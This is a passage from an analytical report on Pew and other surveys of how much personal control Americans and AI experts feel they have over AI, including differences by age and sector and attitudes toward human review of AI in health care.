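Nonresponse is also unlikely to explain why experts are more comfortable than the public with the control they have. The expert share would fall from 38% to the public's 19% only if about 16% of the experts who did not answer were comfortable. The expert majority for more control is less certain, since it would disappear if 49% of nonrespondents wanted more, compared with 57% of respondents.

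### The public's answers since 2024

Pew repeated both questions in June 2025 with 5,023 US adults. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% thought they had little or no control, 30% some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. The share who thought they had little or no control fell 2 points from 2024, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

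The share wanting more control rose from 55% to 61%, well outside the margin of error. Meanwhile, the share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, and the share who were comfortable fell from 19% to 17%. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from people who had been unsure.

Democrats and Republicans barely differed, with 63% and 61% wanting more control over AI and 56% and 58% thinking they had little or none. By contrast, the parties swapped places on confidence in the government after the 2024 election. The control questions aren't about any particular institution, so a change of president gives people little reason to change their answers.

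Many people who want more control over AI are also willing to use it. In the June 2025 survey, 73% said they would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks. Since 61% wanted more control, at least 34% of adults gave both answers.

There are no newer figures for these two questions. The February 2026 results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) include neither, but Pew held back some questions from that survey, and these two may be among them.

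### Why experts differ from the public

Experts may report more control partly because they are young. In June 2025, 42% of adults under 30 thought they had little or no control, compared with 50% of those aged 30 to 49, 61% of those aged 50 to 64 and 74% of those 65 and older. Among Pew's experts, 40% were under 30, 39% were 30 to 44, and only 15% were 45 or older (the rest did not give an age). Applying the public's rates to the experts' ages, with 67% as a rough figure for the oldest group, gives

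(40 × 42% + 39 × 50% + 15 × 67%) ÷ 94 ≈ 49%

A sample of the public with the same age mix as the experts would thus be close to the experts' 46%. The age bands don't match exactly and the surveys were done some months apart, but age seems to account for most of the gap in perceived control, and expertise may add little.

Age explains much less of the experts' comfort. The same calculation gives about 22% comfortable, far below the experts' 38%. A likelier reason is that experts expect to gain from AI. In the 2024 survey, 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. For many experts, "AI in your life" also includes systems they chose or built for their own work.

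The differences among experts fit this explanation. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, report these shares:

| AI experts | Would like more control | Think they have little or no control |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 67% | not given |
| Men | 54% | not given |
| At a college or university | 61% | 47% |
| At a private company | 50% | 46% |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain either gap in the first column. Women were also less likely than men to expect AI to benefit them (64% vs. 81%).

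University and company experts report almost the same lack of control, yet university experts are 11 points more likely to want more control. So how much control people want can't depend only on how much they think they have. Trust may explain the difference, because university experts were also much more likely to have low confidence in companies. People who think a company will use AI responsibly have less need to be able to stop it. This is a guess, because Pew did not publish individual experts' answers to the two questions together.

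The high share of academics in the sample affects this result less than it affects confidence in companies. If the sample had equal numbers from universities and companies, about 56% would want more control, and if three-quarters came from companies, about 53% would.

### Noticing AI and refusing it

People have to know AI is there before they can refuse it. In Pew's survey, 79% of experts said people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they themselves interact with it that often. By February 2026 the public's share had risen to 36%, still less than half the experts' figure.

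Neither number measures actual contact with AI, because the experts were guessing about other people and the public may not count everything that experts would. To many people, "interact" probably suggests typing a question into a chatbot. An expert may also count a social media feed arranged by AI or a bank's automatic fraud check. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults in 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and only 3% named search engines. Yet in the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they do.

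If the experts are even roughly right, people fail to notice much of the AI they encounter and so cannot refuse it. This could distort their answers about control in either direction. Someone who thinks only of chatbots may feel in control because they can choose not to open one, while someone who suspects that AI is everywhere may feel they have no say.

Even people who notice AI may find it hard to opt out, especially if they fear what will happen if they refuse. McClain and colleagues link to an Associated Press story about facial recognition at airports as an example. One of the experts Pew interviewed raised the same problem, wondering whether a traveler can really refuse to have a picture taken, and what would happen to someone who refused while trying to catch a flight home.

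Another expert, who works in government, wanted companies to be transparent and to let people "either opt out or to correct anything that does not represent" them. Opting out affects whether an organization uses AI on someone, the subject of Pew's first question, while correcting an error affects how it does so, the subject of the second. A person who can't stop a lender from using AI may be content if they can see the data and fix mistakes in it, and so could truthfully report no control on the first question and comfort on the second.

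Pew didn't define "control" or say which uses of AI it meant. It told public respondents only that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. One respondent may have wanted a switch to turn off AI features on a phone, and another a legal right to have a person decide on their job application. The answers are good evidence that many people are dissatisfied, but lawmakers and companies can learn little from them about which powers people want.

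Some risks are also beyond personal control, however Pew defined it. In the 2024 survey, 78% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others. A criminal can imitate the voice of someone who has never used AI and has opted out of everything. Protection against such impersonation has to come from laws, companies or the police.

### Personal control and human oversight

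Personal control is a person's say over how AI is used in their own life. Human oversight means that someone, not necessarily the person affected, reviews or decides what an AI system does. A hospital has human oversight if a radiologist checks every scan that AI reads, but its patients have no personal control if nobody asks them before using AI on their scans.

People also choose to use AI for medical questions, and no doctor has to check the answers. In June 2026, half of chatbot users, or about a quarter of all US adults, said they ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

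The same survey covered both ideas. It sampled 3,488 adults and has a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points. Giancarlo Pasquini, who co-wrote the comparison of experts and the public, also co-wrote two reports on this survey.

Pew adapted its two earlier questions about control over AI to health care, replacing "control" with "say" and asking in both about whether providers use AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) found that 53% of respondents thought they had little or no say, while 17% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. Some 63% wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with the amount they had, and 16% were not sure. These figures are similar to the 2025 results for AI in general, but the questions differ too much to show a trend.

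The survey also gives more direct evidence that many people can't tell when others use AI on them. When asked whether a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Even among people with postgraduate degrees, 48% were not sure. Most people said providers should tell patients when they use AI to make a diagnosis (81%) or schedule an appointment (56%). Telling patients doesn't give them a say in whether AI is used, but they can hardly object if they don't know about it.

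The second report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), was published in October and is mainly about human oversight. It describes how people responded to eight tasks that AI might do. For each task, people could say that they would accept AI working alone, that they would accept it only if a human did a final review, or that they wanted AI to have no part in it.

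Translating for patients was the most widely accepted task. Some 78% were open to it (52% with a final human review and 26% with AI working alone), while 12% wanted AI to have no part in it. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling. About half or more would let AI analyze scans or explain lab results if a human reviewed its work. Decisions on insurance claims were the least accepted. Only 5% would let AI make them alone, and 46% wanted AI to have no part in them.

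Human review makes AI acceptable to many people, but to fewer when more is at stake. Who does the review may also matter. A doctor who checks a scan is supposed to act in the patient's interest, while an insurer's claim reviewer works for the company that would have to pay. Pew did not ask people for their reasons, so this is only one possible explanation for the resistance to AI in insurance.

Many people who would accept AI with a human reviewer may still be uncomfortable with it. When Pew asked about AI in people's own health care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. A Gallup poll found somewhat more favorable views. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that patients are more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assume, and that human oversight is what persuades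 them.

Human oversight does not remove people's wish for a personal say over AI. Since 78% were open to AI translation and 63% wanted more say over AI in their care, at least 41% of adults held both views. A hospital could have a person review every AI system it runs, and these patients could still want to be asked. Human oversight and personal control are easy to confuse in other polls, too. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. They were endorsing control by people in general, which a government could provide without letting any individual opt out.
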